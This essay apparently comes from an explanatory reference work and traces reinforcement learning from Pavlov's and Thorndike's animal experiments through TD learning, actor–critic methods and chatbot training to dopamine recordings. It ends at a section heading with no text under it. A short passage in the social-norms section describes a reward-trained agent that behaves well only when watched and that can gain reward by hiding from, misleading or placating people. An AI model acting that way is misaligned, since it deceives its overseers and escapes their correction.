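# Psychological foundations of reinforcement learning and their relevance to machine learning design

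## Animal learning experiments and the reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. Programs that learn this way play Go and poker better than people do, and AI companies use a version of the method to train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly.

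Reinforcement learning grew out of two older fields. One is the experimental psychology of animal learning, which also supplied the name. The term "reinforcement" seems to have entered the study of learning with the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's book on conditioned reflexes. The other is optimal control, a branch of engineering mathematics that did not involve animals and mostly did not involve learning. An idea's origin matters because ideas from psychology come with decades of experiments that can show where an algorithm and an animal differ, while an idea from control theory may be sound mathematics without describing any animal.

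### Dogs, cats and levers

While studying digestion in dogs, the Russian physiologist Pavlov used minor surgery to measure their saliva accurately. One dog began to salivate about five seconds after it received food and produced about six drops. Pavlov then started a metronome shortly before each feeding, and after several repetitions the dog salivated to the metronome as it had to the food. Dogs could also learn to respond to a signal that came before the metronome. An assistant showed a black square to a dog that already salivated to the metronome, then started the metronome and gave no food. Within ten such pairings the dog salivated at the square, although food had never followed it. Pavlov thought this kind of learning was clearly useful, because a small animal needs to respond to the sight and sound of a predator before the teeth and claws can harm it.

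Psychologists call this Pavlovian conditioning. The animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, and the outcome arrives whatever the animal does.

In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published experiments on how cats learn to escape from boxes. He distrusted the anecdotes about clever pets that filled the animal psychology of the day, and wanted results that others could check. He shut hungry cats in wooden boxes, with food in sight outside, and timed their escapes. In the simplest box, a cat could draw the bolt by clawing, biting or rubbing against a wire loop in the right way. The loop hung six inches above the floor. At first most cats squeezed at every gap and clawed at everything in reach, paying little attention to the food, until a paw happened to catch the loop. One cat needed 160 seconds on its first trial, then 30, 90 and 60. After that it never took longer than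 30 seconds, and on its twenty-fourth trial it escaped in seven. Cats also learned acts that had no mechanical connection to the door. Thorndike released cats from another box whenever they licked themselves, and they soon learned to start licking right after being put inside.

Thorndike proposed that pleasure "stamped in" the successful impulse while the others faded. By 1911 he had turned this into the law of effect. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction accompanies or closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. To keep the law from being empty, he defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to reach or keep. He also saw that timing would matter. A cat should learn quickly if the door opened one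 second after the right movement, but would almost certainly never learn if it opened 500 seconds after.

This second kind of learning is instrumental conditioning, in which the animal learns which actions bring about an outcome. Thorndike's cat had to take the right action to get out of the box, whereas Pavlov's dog got its food whatever it did. In practice the two kinds can be hard to separate. A rabbit that hears a tone before each puff of air to the eye learns to close its inner eyelid in time, and closing the lid is an action that benefits the rabbit, even though the puff comes anyway. Still, the distinction corresponds fairly well to the one between predicting what will happen and choosing what to do about it, both of which a learning program may have to do.

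B. F. Skinner, whose main work on the subject began in the 1930s, studied instrumental learning. Thorndike had run separate trials, but Skinner left a rat or a pigeon in a chamber with a lever or a key and let it act without interruption for long stretches. A fixed rule, the schedule of reinforcement, determined which presses produced food or water, and Skinner studied how the rate of pressing changed with the rule. He also trained difficult acts by rewarding rough approximations first, a method he called shaping. Skinner disliked explaining behaviour by associations inside the animal's head. He preferred to say that consequences select behaviour from whatever the animal spontaneously does. Reinforcement learning has itself been accused of ignoring what happens inside the learner, as discussed below.

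### The problem in formal terms

Suppose a rat enters a maze at junction A. A left turn leads to a box with two food pellets, and the run ends there. A right turn leads to junction B, where the left arm is empty and the right arm holds four pellets.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here A or B. The *actions* are left and right. The *reward* is the number of pellets that follows each action, so a right turn at A earns zero. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "right at A, right at B". The standard theory also requires the Markov property, which means that the state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. A maze junction easily meets this condition, but most situations in an animal's life probably do not, unless the state includes a good deal of memory.

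What the agent should maximise is the total reward still to come. The *value* of a state *s* is the average of that total when the agent starts in *s* and follows its policy:

V(*s*) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward after the next action, R₂ is the reward after the action following that, and so on. E is the average over random outcomes, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

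If γ = 0.9 and a rat always turns right, the next reward at B is 4, so V(B) = 4. At A the next reward is 0 and the one after it is 4, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Turning left at A is worth only 2, so turning right is better even though it brings no immediate reward. This is why reward and value need separate names. If γ is 0.4 instead, turning right at A is worth only 1.6, and the nearer, left-hand box is the better choice. Value also depends on the policy. A rat that turns at random at B can expect two pellets there instead of four, so with γ = 0.9, turning right at A is worth 1.8 and the left-hand box is again the better choice.

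Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, says that theorists introduced the discount factor to keep the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. Discounting also happens to match the preference of people and animals for sooner rewards. However, it represents only one kind of impatience, because multiplying by γ at every step amounts to assuming a constant interest rate on reward, or a constant chance per step that the task will stop.

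### Where psychology met control theory

The calculation for junction A used the value of junction B. That relation holds in general. The value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state:

V(*s*) = E[R₁ + γV(*s*′)]

where *s*′ is the state that comes next. This is a form of the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who in the 1950s was working on how to steer a system over time at the least cost. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, solves the equation by sweeping through all the states again and again, correcting each value from the values of its neighbours until they agree. Bellman also gave the field its standard description of a task, the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, actions, rewards and probabilities that the maze example used informally.

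Dynamic programming needs the probabilities of every transition and reward in advance, which Niv points out is unreasonable to expect of an animal in a conditioning experiment. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes dynamic programming and reinforcement learning as solving the same equation from different information. A reinforcement learner learns only from the transitions it experiences and updates only its value estimate for the current state. It can therefore tackle problems too large or too poorly known for dynamic programming, but it converges more slowly and with weaker guarantees. In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matched or outperformed reinforcement learning where it was feasible.

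Computer scientists had meanwhile been trying to mechanise the law of effect. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in which a pain signal cancelled the machine's tentative choices and a pleasure signal made them permanent. Marvin Minsky built a trial-and-error learning machine in the early 1950s. In 1961 he named the problem of how a system should divide credit for a success among the many decisions that preceded it. Thorndike's delayed door had hinted at this problem. Work on trial-and-error learning declined through the 1960s and 1970s as most researchers turned to supervised learning, in which a program receives the right answer for each training example. Many of them seem to have thought they were still studying trial and error.

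In a series of papers from 1972, Harry Klopf argued that learning research had lost the hedonic side of behaviour, the drive to get some results from the world and avoid others. His ideas strongly influenced Richard Sutton, who had majored in psychology, and Andrew Barto, the computer scientist who supervised Sutton's doctorate. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton said they settled on two essentials. Learning had to be associative, tying actions to situations, and the feedback had to be evaluative, meaning that the learner finds out how good or bad its action was but not what it should have done instead. Around 1981 the two published a model of Pavlovian conditioning that learned from changes between successive predictions, the idea now known as temporal-difference learning. By 1983, with Charles Anderson, they had used it in a program that learned to balance a pole on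 a moving cart.

Chris Watkins connected reinforcement learning to Bellman's dynamic programming at the end of the 1980s. In *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls realising that reinforcement learning could be seen as "incremental dynamic programming" by an agent exploring a Markov decision process. This idea led to Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state (four numbers, for the rat) and corrects these values one step at a time. In spring 1989, Barto was on sabbatical in Cambridge, visiting Watkins's college. Watkins gave him an early draft, which then reached Sutton.

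Broadly, psychology contributed trial-and-error search, selection by consequences, and the linking of actions to situations. It also contributed the idea behind Pavlov's black square, that something which has predicted a reward can itself act as a reward. Bellman contributed the state as a complete summary, value as an expected sum, the equation relating neighbouring values, and a precise sense in which a policy can be optimal. Temporal-difference learning has roots in both fields. Sutton and Barto reached it through animal learning, but Arthur Samuel had used a version of it in a checkers program in 1959 without reference to animals.

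The single reward number used in reinforcement learning is questionable as a model of animal learning. Thorndike wrote of satisfaction and discomfort in general, but his puzzle-box experiments did not show that an animal adds up all its outcomes on one scale. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) describes a songbird experiment that provides evidence against a single scale. Strobe flashes taught the birds to avoid a place but did not change their song, while bursts of noise changed their song but not their choice of place. In a standard reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, any penalty counts against whatever the agent has just been doing.

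### Whether reinforcement learning is behaviourism

Behaviourism, the dominant school of psychology in the early and middle twentieth century, held that a science of learning should study observable stimuli, responses and consequences rather than the mind. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning adopted this commitment along with behaviourism's vocabulary. They write that both describe learning through observable events and measure outcomes rather than internal processes. In their view, both also assume that people and animals learn by the same mechanisms, and a policy converges much as a habit forms. On their account, the agent's parameters record which outputs have led to reward but hold no structured understanding of why. They connect this with Noam Chomsky's objection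 that behaviourist theories of language cannot distinguish a speaker who has learned the rules from one who has memorised the right responses.

Few reinforcement learning methods learn only stimulus–response rules such as "at A, turn right; at B, turn right". Agents that do are the kind of creature Skinner's critics had in mind. A value function is an internal estimate of future reward, which the agent consults before acting. Many agents also learn a model of where each action leads and what reward it brings, and use it to work out the consequences of routes they have not tried. Edward Tolman proposed something close to this for rats in the 1940s, under the name of cognitive maps, in opposition to the stimulus–response theorists. Strict behaviourists refused to posit internal states of this sort.

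Eponon and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning entangles the reward, the policy and the value estimates so that none can change without the others. This seems wrong as a description of the formal problem. The theory places the computation of reward outside the agent, and the pole-balancing program of 1983 kept its policy and value estimates in separate components.

A narrower argument survives. A value is a single number that doesn't include the reasons behind it, and a learned model can be just a table of transitions. Nothing in the formal problem guarantees that an agent that understands one fact will also understand closely related ones, as someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The authors mainly want this guarantee, and they argue that deep learning doesn't provide it either. They allow that a network can behave systematically when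 designers add the right corrections, but hold that it then does so despite its architecture.

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Associationists held that learning consists of gradual adjustments to associations based on experience, and conditioning was an early attempt to model this process. Rothschild thinks deep learning has partly vindicated them, because one gradual, error-driven mechanism works for language, images and games. The vindication is modest, since the mechanism works inside architectures that no associationist envisaged. This reading seems safer, because an algorithm's origins in conditioning experiments do not by themselves determine what it can learn. Any limit has to be shown for the particular component that is supposed to have it.

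### Social norms as a hard case

A *social norm* is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, upheld by other people's reactions. These reactions, called *sanctions*, show approval or disapproval of someone's behaviour and range from a nod of thanks to a fine.

A designer can use the law of effect to discourage a behavior by giving a robot a negative reward whenever somebody yells at it, but this does not teach the robot that the behavior is unacceptable. In the maze, if onlookers disapprove of taking the four pellets and their disapproval counts as −1, then with γ = 0.9 the right-hand route is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. That is still more than the two pellets on the left, so the agent keeps taking the four. If the penalty is −3, the route is worth only 0.9 and the agent turns left. But if the onlookers are there only half the time and the agent cannot tell when, the average penalty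 is −1.5, the route is worth 2.25, and the agent takes the four pellets again. The agent has learned only how much disapproval reduces its expected reward, which depends on how likely it is to get caught.

Evaluative feedback also conveys classifications poorly. A learner who is shouted at can tell that an action was bad but not which feature of it was objectionable, and a norm covers many cases to which nobody has yet reacted. When nearly everyone complies, sanctions are rare, so a learner that depends on the consequences of its own actions gets little information. People overcome this by watching what happens to others and by being told. Thorndike, who believed that the law of effect and a companion law of repetition could account for all learning, doubted that seeing another's act could teach anything by itself.

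In the formal theory of reinforcement learning, an agent cannot change its reward at will. But when the signal is human disapproval, the agent can influence it by avoiding, misleading or placating people. An agent trained to minimise frowns gains as much by staying out of sight as by stopping the behaviour that people disapprove of.

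## Learning from prediction errors: from blocking to temporal-difference learning

An agent that doesn't initially know the values of its states has to estimate them from experience. Most reinforcement learning methods do this by making predictions and correcting them when they are wrong. Psychologists reached the same idea in the late 1960s, after Leon Kamin found that a rat can repeatedly get a shock just as a light goes off without learning to fear the light.

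### Kamin's blocking experiment

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, asked what happens when a new cue accompanies one the animal has already learned about. The usual view then was that an animal learns about a cue if the cue and the outcome occur close together in time.

In Kamin's experiments, hungry rats pressed a bar for food pellets. A cue came on four times in each two-hour session, typically for three minutes, and ended with a half-second shock that the rat could not prevent. The cue was a white noise, a ceiling light, or both. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the presses during the cue by the total presses during the cue and the three minutes before it. This ratio is 0.50 if the cue makes no difference and 0 if the rat stops pressing.

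One group had 16 pairings of the noise with shock, then eight in which the noise and light came on together before the shock. When Kamin tested these rats with the light alone, their ratio was 0.45, so they hardly feared it. Rats that had only the eight joint pairings scored 0.05, although both groups had experienced the light before a shock equally often and at the same interval. A third group, which had 24 pairings of noise with shock and never saw the light during training, scored 0.44, almost the same as the first. Kamin called the effect blocking, because earlier learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light. It also appeared when he swapped the two cues.

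Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, write that blocking ruled out the hypothesis that closeness in time is sufficient for learning. Closeness in time may still be necessary.

Kamin first guessed that the rats were too absorbed by the noise to notice the light. His own data refuted this. Among 153 rats trained on the noise, the typical ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 the first time the light accompanied it, so the light had disturbed them. For another group, the noise and light together meant that no shock would come. After a single such trial, these rats' ratio was 0.31, while rats that heard the noise alone without a shock were still at 0.02. Rats evidently could learn about the added light very quickly when it gave them new information.

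He then raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he first introduced the light. Blocking almost vanished, with a ratio of 0.14. Rats that received the stronger shock from the beginning still showed blocking, at 0.36, so the change in the shock mattered, not its strength. Kamin concluded that an animal learns about a cue only if the outcome surprises it.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put surprise into an equation. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call theirs the most influential theory of associative learning. For each cue present on a trial, the rule is:

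ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the cue's associative strength, or how strongly the animal connects it with the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on this trial. The learning rate has two parts, α, which depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β, which depends on the outcome. Both are between 0 and 1. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, which is larger for a stronger shock and zero if nothing happens. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present and represents what the animal expects, so the bracketed term, λ − ΣV, is a prediction error.

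The Rescorla-Wagner model was new in comparing λ, the maximum associative strength the outcome can support, with the summed strength of all the cues present. Earlier rules compared λ with the strength of each cue separately, so a light with no strength of its own would have gained strength at the full rate, even if the noise presented with it already predicted the outcome.

Suppose αβ is 0.5 for both cues and λ is 1. The first pairing raises cue A's associative strength from 0 to 0.5, the second to 0.75, and the sixth to about 0.98. When cue B is then presented with A, the animal already expects 0.98, so the error is about 0.02 and B gains half of that, or 0.01. Without the pretraining, the error would have been 1 and B would have gained 0.5. If the shock becomes strong enough to raise λ to 2 when B appears, the error is about 1.02 and B gains 0.51, which corresponds to Kamin's result with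 the stronger shock.

With these rates, the remaining prediction error falls to zero in a single trial, and B gains no associative strength afterwards. Kamin found a similar pattern in rats. Blocked rats later learned to fear the light slightly faster than rats that had never received it with a shock, so the joint trials had some lasting effect. But one joint trial gave them as large an advantage as eight did.

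The rule also covers cases unlike blocking. If an experimenter trains A and B separately until each has a strength of 1, and then presents them together with the usual single outcome, the animal expects 2 and gets 1. The error is −1, and both cues lose strength even though the outcome has followed them every time. Rescorla reported this effect, called overexpectation, in 1970. If food always follows A alone but never follows A and B together, B's strength becomes negative. B is then a conditioned inhibitor, a cue that suppresses responding to other cues.

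The engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had first described the same formula as a way to train simple neural networks, as Sutton and Barto point out in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987). Samuel Gershman's textbook chapter *Learning to predict* shows that the formula is gradient descent on the squared prediction error, so each trial changes the strengths in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Rescorla and Wagner had arrived at this standard method of statistical fitting through experiments on fear conditioning in rats.

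### From trials to moments

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event. It does not distinguish a cue that comes one second before the food from one that comes a minute before, and it does not represent which of two cues came first. It also omits the time between trials, which affects how fast animals learn.

The Rescorla–Wagner model also fails to explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns from a cue that has itself become a predictor. Pavlov's dog began to salivate at a black square because it was followed by the metronome, which already predicted food, although no food followed the square. If such a pairing counts as one trial, λ is 0 and ΣV is 1, so the square's value should instead drop to −0.5, making it a sign that no food is coming.

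Sutton and Barto solved both problems by changing what the animal predicts. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule the animal predicts the outcome of the present trial. In their version it predicts value, the discounted total of all reward still to come, and does so at every moment. The Bellman equation makes this possible. If the values are correct, V(*s*) equals the average of *r* + γV(*s*′), where *r* is the next reward and *s*′ the next state. The difference between the two sides should then average zero, and the learner can compute it for each step as soon as that step is over:

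δ = *r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*)

This is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The learner adds ηδ to V(*s*), where η (eta) is the learning rate. A positive δ means that the reward just received, together with the prediction from the new state, is better than the old prediction. The learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, because V(*s*′) estimates the rewards still to come. Correcting one estimate using another is called bootstrapping.

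If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and δ reduces to *r* − V(*s*). When V(*s*) is the sum of the strengths of the cues present, this is the Rescorla–Wagner error.

Suppose that for Pavlov's dog the metronome has a value of 1 and the square has a value of 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. When the metronome follows the square, δ = 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so the square gains 0.45 without any food. When the metronome then ends without food, the metronome's value falls to 0.5. The square's gain should therefore be temporary. *Learning to predict* cites experiments in which animals responded to such a cue at first but, after many more pairings, came to treat it as an inhibitor.

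A longer example shows how the error moves to earlier moments over trials. A light comes on at unpredictable times, lasts three seconds and ends with food worth 1. Each second is a separate state. Let γ = 1 and η = 0.5. The value of the time before the light stays at 0 because the learner cannot predict when the light will come on. The table gives δ at four moments in selected trials.

| Trial | Light comes on | Second 1 to second 2 | Second 2 to second 3 | Food arrives |
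|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

On trial 1, only the food produces a prediction error, which raises the value of second 3 to 0.5. On trial 2, entering second 3 therefore produces a positive prediction error, and half of this error is added to the value of second 2. Second 1 gains value only on trial 3, so the light itself first produces an error on trial 4. By trial 10, almost all of the error occurs when the light comes on, and the food produces hardly any.

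The prediction errors in every row add up to 1 because the learner expects nothing before the light and ends up with 1. Learning moves this error to the earliest event that predicts the food. If the experimenter withholds the food on trial 11, δ is about −1 when the food was due. Some dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in a very similar pattern.

### Eligibility traces

In the table, value takes three trials to spread back three seconds from the food. With a hundred steps between cue and food, the cue would take a hundred trials to gain any value. Eligibility traces speed this up by marking each state the agent visits. The mark fades with time, and when an error occurs, the learner corrects every marked state in proportion to what remains of its mark.

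At each step the learner multiplies every trace by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then adds ηδ times each state's trace to that state's value. Here λ is the trace-decay parameter, a number between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to Rescorla and Wagner's λ.

If λ is 0.5 in the example above, the three seconds of light have traces of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 when the food first arrives, so their values immediately rise by 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The first second therefore reaches in one trial the value that took three trials without traces. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step version in the table. With λ at 1, every state's value is updated using the whole of the reward that actually followed, and the intermediate predictions have in effect no influence. Longer traces carry information about reward back to earlier states faster, but they also make the values noisier, because every chance event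 on the way to the outcome changes the values of all the states before it.

The idea of an eligibility trace comes from research on conditioning. Pavlov's dogs could learn even when the cue ended some time before the food came, and he supposed that a stimulus leaves a fading trace in the nervous system. Clark Hull made such traces part of his theory of behaviour in the 1940s. In 1972, Klopf applied the idea to single neurons. He proposed that a connection that has just helped a neuron to fire remains open to change for a short while, and that whatever follows then strengthens or weakens it. Sutton and Barto used this proposal in their 1981 model. Pavlov's trace is a lingering copy of the cue that can itself produce a response, whereas an eligibility trace produces no response and only marks which predictions the next error will change.

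### Using the error to choose actions

So far the learner only predicts, as Pavlov's dog did. Two methods use the same error to choose actions.

Watkins's Q-learning corrects Q(*s*, *a*), its stored value for action *a* in state *s*, by means of the error

δ = *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

where "max" picks the highest-valued action in the next state. Suppose the rat in the earlier maze goes right twice on every run, to the four pellets beyond junction B, with γ at 0.9, η at 0.5 and all values starting at 0. The first run raises the value of turning right at B to 2, but turning right at A gains nothing, because B still had no value when the rat arrived there. On the second run it gains 0.9. After four runs it stands at about 2.5, more than the two pellets to the left of A, and it is on its way to 3.6.

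Because of the "max", Q-learning can find the value of the best behaviour even while the agent behaves differently. If the rat turns at random at B, Q-learning still arrives at 3.6 for a right turn at A, as long as the rat tries every action often enough. A program can therefore learn from records of how people or other programs behaved.

An actor–critic method has two components. The critic learns the values of states from δ, as above. The actor holds the policy and uses the same δ to make the action just taken more or less likely. If the critic values A at 1 and B at 2, a right turn at A gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and the actor becomes more likely to turn right there, even though no food has appeared yet.

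In Sutton, Barto and Anderson's 1983 pole-balancing program, the only reward signal was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. Without a critic, the program would have had nothing to learn from during a long run. The critic learned which positions tended to come before failure, and after that every move towards or away from them immediately produced a prediction error. This is the law of effect with a learned prediction in place of Thorndike's satisfaction. The program also combines classical and instrumental conditioning, since the critic learns what predicts reward and the actor learns what to do.

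### What the models explain, and what they miss

TD models of conditioning explain what the Rescorla–Wagner rule explains, as well as second-order conditioning. Dudhabhate and Costa write that these models also explain how animals time their responses to match the outcome.

The TD rule also led to at least one surprising prediction, about blocking experiments in which the new cue begins before the old one. By the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the new cue should gain no value, because the old one still predicts the food. By the TD rule, the new cue should gain value because it predicts the old cue, which already has value. In 1987 James Kehoe and colleagues ran this experiment on the blinking response of rabbits, and the rabbits did learn about the earlier cue.

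Latent inhibition is harder to explain. In 1959 Robert Lubow and Ulric Moore showed that animals learn more slowly about a cue they have already met many times with nothing following it. During those early exposures the animal expects no outcome and gets none, so the prediction error is zero in both models and the exposures should not affect later learning.

Extinction causes a different problem for these models. When a cue stops bringing food, the error is negative and the cue's value falls back to 0, its value before training. But in animals, the response partly returns after a rest, or after the food or shock occurs once more by itself, and relearning is faster than the first learning. Some of the original association must therefore survive, and a single number that has returned to 0 cannot represent it. This matters when trying to remove an animal's behaviour by withholding reward, because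 the behaviour may return.

One repair is to have the learner track its uncertainty. *Learning to predict* describes a version in which the learning rate for a cue falls as the learner becomes more confident about it, even if that confidence comes from seeing the cue followed by nothing. If the starting uncertainty and the noise in the outcome both have a variance of 1, the learning rate is 0.5 when a new cue is first paired with food. If the cue has already appeared three times without food, the rate is 0.2. The same mathematics covers backward blocking, in which an animal learns about two cues together and then about one of them alone, and its response to the absent cue declines. Neither of the simpler rules changes the strength of an absent cue.

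However, confidence is probably not the whole explanation. Pearce and Bouton report several experiments in which latent inhibition depended on context. An animal that has become used to a tone in one box learns about it more readily in a different box. If the animal had simply become certain about the tone, it would learn just as slowly in the new box.

In other theories, the attention an animal pays to a cue changes with learning, which the equations represent by letting α vary. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that α rises for a cue that predicts the outcome better than everything else present, and falls for one that doesn't. In his theory, each cue has its own error, λ − V, calculated from that cue's V alone rather than from the sum across all the cues present. Blocking happens, on this account, because the animal learns that the light predicts nothing the noise doesn't already predict,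 and stops attending to the light.

Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed nearly the reverse. In their theory, an animal attends to a cue whose consequences it cannot yet predict, so α on one trial depends on the size of the prediction error on the previous trial. Once the animal knows what a cue means, it can respond without thinking further about it. The theory easily explains latent inhibition, because an animal soon stops attending to a tone that reliably leads to nothing.

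There is evidence for both theories. Experimenters trained animals on coloured line patterns in which colour signalled reward and orientation was irrelevant, then switched to new colours and orientations. In some of these experiments, animals learned the new problem faster if colour still signalled reward, as Mackintosh's theory predicts. But Hall and Pearce found that rats that had learned that a tone signalled a weak shock were slow to learn that it now signalled a stronger one, even though the tone had been a reliable predictor. Pearce and Bouton call the findings on Mackintosh's prediction contradictory. Perhaps animals use both rules, attending to reliable cues when they act and to uncertain ones when they learn.

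The encyclopedia article *Kamin's Blocking Effect* notes that attention theories and the Rescorla–Wagner rule make different predictions about blocking. In an attention theory, the animal can only find out that the light is redundant at the end of the first joint trial, so it should learn about the light normally on that trial. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts blocking from the first joint trial. Experimenters have found blocking after a single joint trial, which favours this rule. In one study, rabbits that had shown blocking to a light later learned about it as fast as rabbits that had never seen it. This also favours the rule, because rabbits that had learned to ignore the light should have learned more slowly.

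Other results suggest that attention plays a role. When Kamin gave some rats an unexpected second shock five seconds after the usual one on each joint trial, they learned about the light. In separate tests the second shock did not speed up learning, so it does not seem to have acted like a stronger shock. Dudhabhate and Costa add that experimenters can undo blocking by making the reward smaller or changing its sensory properties. A smaller reward gives a negative error, which should make the new cue an inhibitor, and a different reward of equal value gives no error. Pearce and Bouton conclude that blocking probably has more than one cause, which the evidence seems to require.

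Prioritised replay is a rough machine-learning counterpart to Pearce and Hall's idea. Many Q-learning programs store past experience and go over it repeatedly. With prioritised replay, they return most often to the steps whose most recent error was large.

### TD errors in current machine learning

In 1988 Sutton presented TD methods as a general way of learning to predict. They remain standard when an agent must learn long sequences of actions from recorded data, as in much research on robot control.

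Their main weakness there comes from bootstrapping. Each value estimate is calculated from the next one and includes its error, so a bias of only 0.002 per step adds up to 1 over 500 steps, which may be as much as the whole reward. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this on a simulated combination lock with 512 states. One-step Q-learning with a neural network built up large errors, and the researchers found no settings that fixed this.

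Looking several steps ahead before bootstrapping shortens the chain, but it brings in the mistakes of whoever produced the data. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) have the program follow the recorded action at each step only if it rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. Otherwise, the program bootstraps immediately. The best possible behaviour from a state must on average earn at least as much as the recorded behaviour, so *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) instead penalises pairs of estimates that break this rule. This method did better than both one-step and multi-step learning on simulated walking and object-handling tasks.

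When developers began to train chatbots on human ratings, they mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor–critic method. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The critic was usually a copy of the language model that output a single number. *Start Classifying* (2026) describes how PPO assigns credit to a token by adding up the TD errors from that token onwards, multiplying each successive error by a further factor of γλ. This is the eligibility trace viewed forward from an action to later errors, instead of back from an error to earlier actions.

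Many developers have since dropped the critic. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), recent reasoning systems train without a value network, which avoids running a second model as large as the first. The most common replacement is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 each, the average is 0.5. Before any rescaling, every token in a right answer gets +0.5 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.5.

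That is still a prediction error, but no longer a temporal-difference one. It treats the whole answer as a single trial without separate time steps, much as the Rescorla–Wagner error treats a conditioning trial. If a wrong answer contains twenty sound steps and one mistake, every step receives the same blame. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) gives this as the main reason for restoring the critic, but notes that an accurate critic is difficult and expensive to train. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that using groups also delays training, which has to wait for the slowest answer in each group.

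The newest results suggest that researchers may have dropped the critic more for convenience than on principle. In *S3AC* (2026), a method with a critic maintained its performance on a 35-billion-parameter model while generating one answer per question, whereas the critic-free methods in the comparison improved at first and then declined. *VIMPO* (2026) derives a one-step TD error from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate critic.

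*Unlocking the Critic* describes a more radical use. Its method trains a critic in the ordinary way, freezes it, and then uses its predictions of success as the only reward for further training. The learned predictor replaces the outcome, as the metronome replaced food for Pavlov's dog. The dog would have stopped responding to the metronome if food had never followed it again, but a frozen critic's predictions keep acting as rewards even where they are wrong. The quality of the further training therefore depends on how well the critic had learned before it was frozen.

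## Dopamine as a prediction-error signal

Sutton and Barto developed the temporal-difference error to explain behaviour and to train programs, and had no evidence that any brain computed it. In the mid-1990s, a few researchers who knew both computer science and neuroscience noticed that this error closely matched the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys.

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Most of the neurons discussed here lie in two small midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They send fibres to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. The lower part of the striatum is called the nucleus accumbens.

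### Recordings from monkeys

Researchers had already linked dopamine to reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects, and rats will press a bar to stimulate the nerve pathways associated with it, often choosing this over food or sex. Animals learn more slowly to press a bar for food if a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) proposed a more exact role for dopamine, based on recordings from single neurons in awake monkeys.

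In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment when the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time.

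Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed each of these responses. The TD error behaves the same way in the earlier example of a light followed by food.

The neurons were also sensitive to timing. When experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the neurons again responded to it with a burst. They also paused at the usual time if the juice was late, but not if it had already come. A learner that only counts the time since the light would pause in both cases, because it would still expect juice at the usual time. The monkeys seem to have known that each trial brought only one drop.

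Schultz and colleagues modelled this timing by giving every moment after the light its own adjustable prediction, but wrote that almost nothing was known about how brains keep track of those moments. They also doubted that a single number could be enough to guide learning, because the neurons responded alike to juice and to pieces of apple. An animal that learned from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

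### Stimulating dopamine neurons undoes blocking

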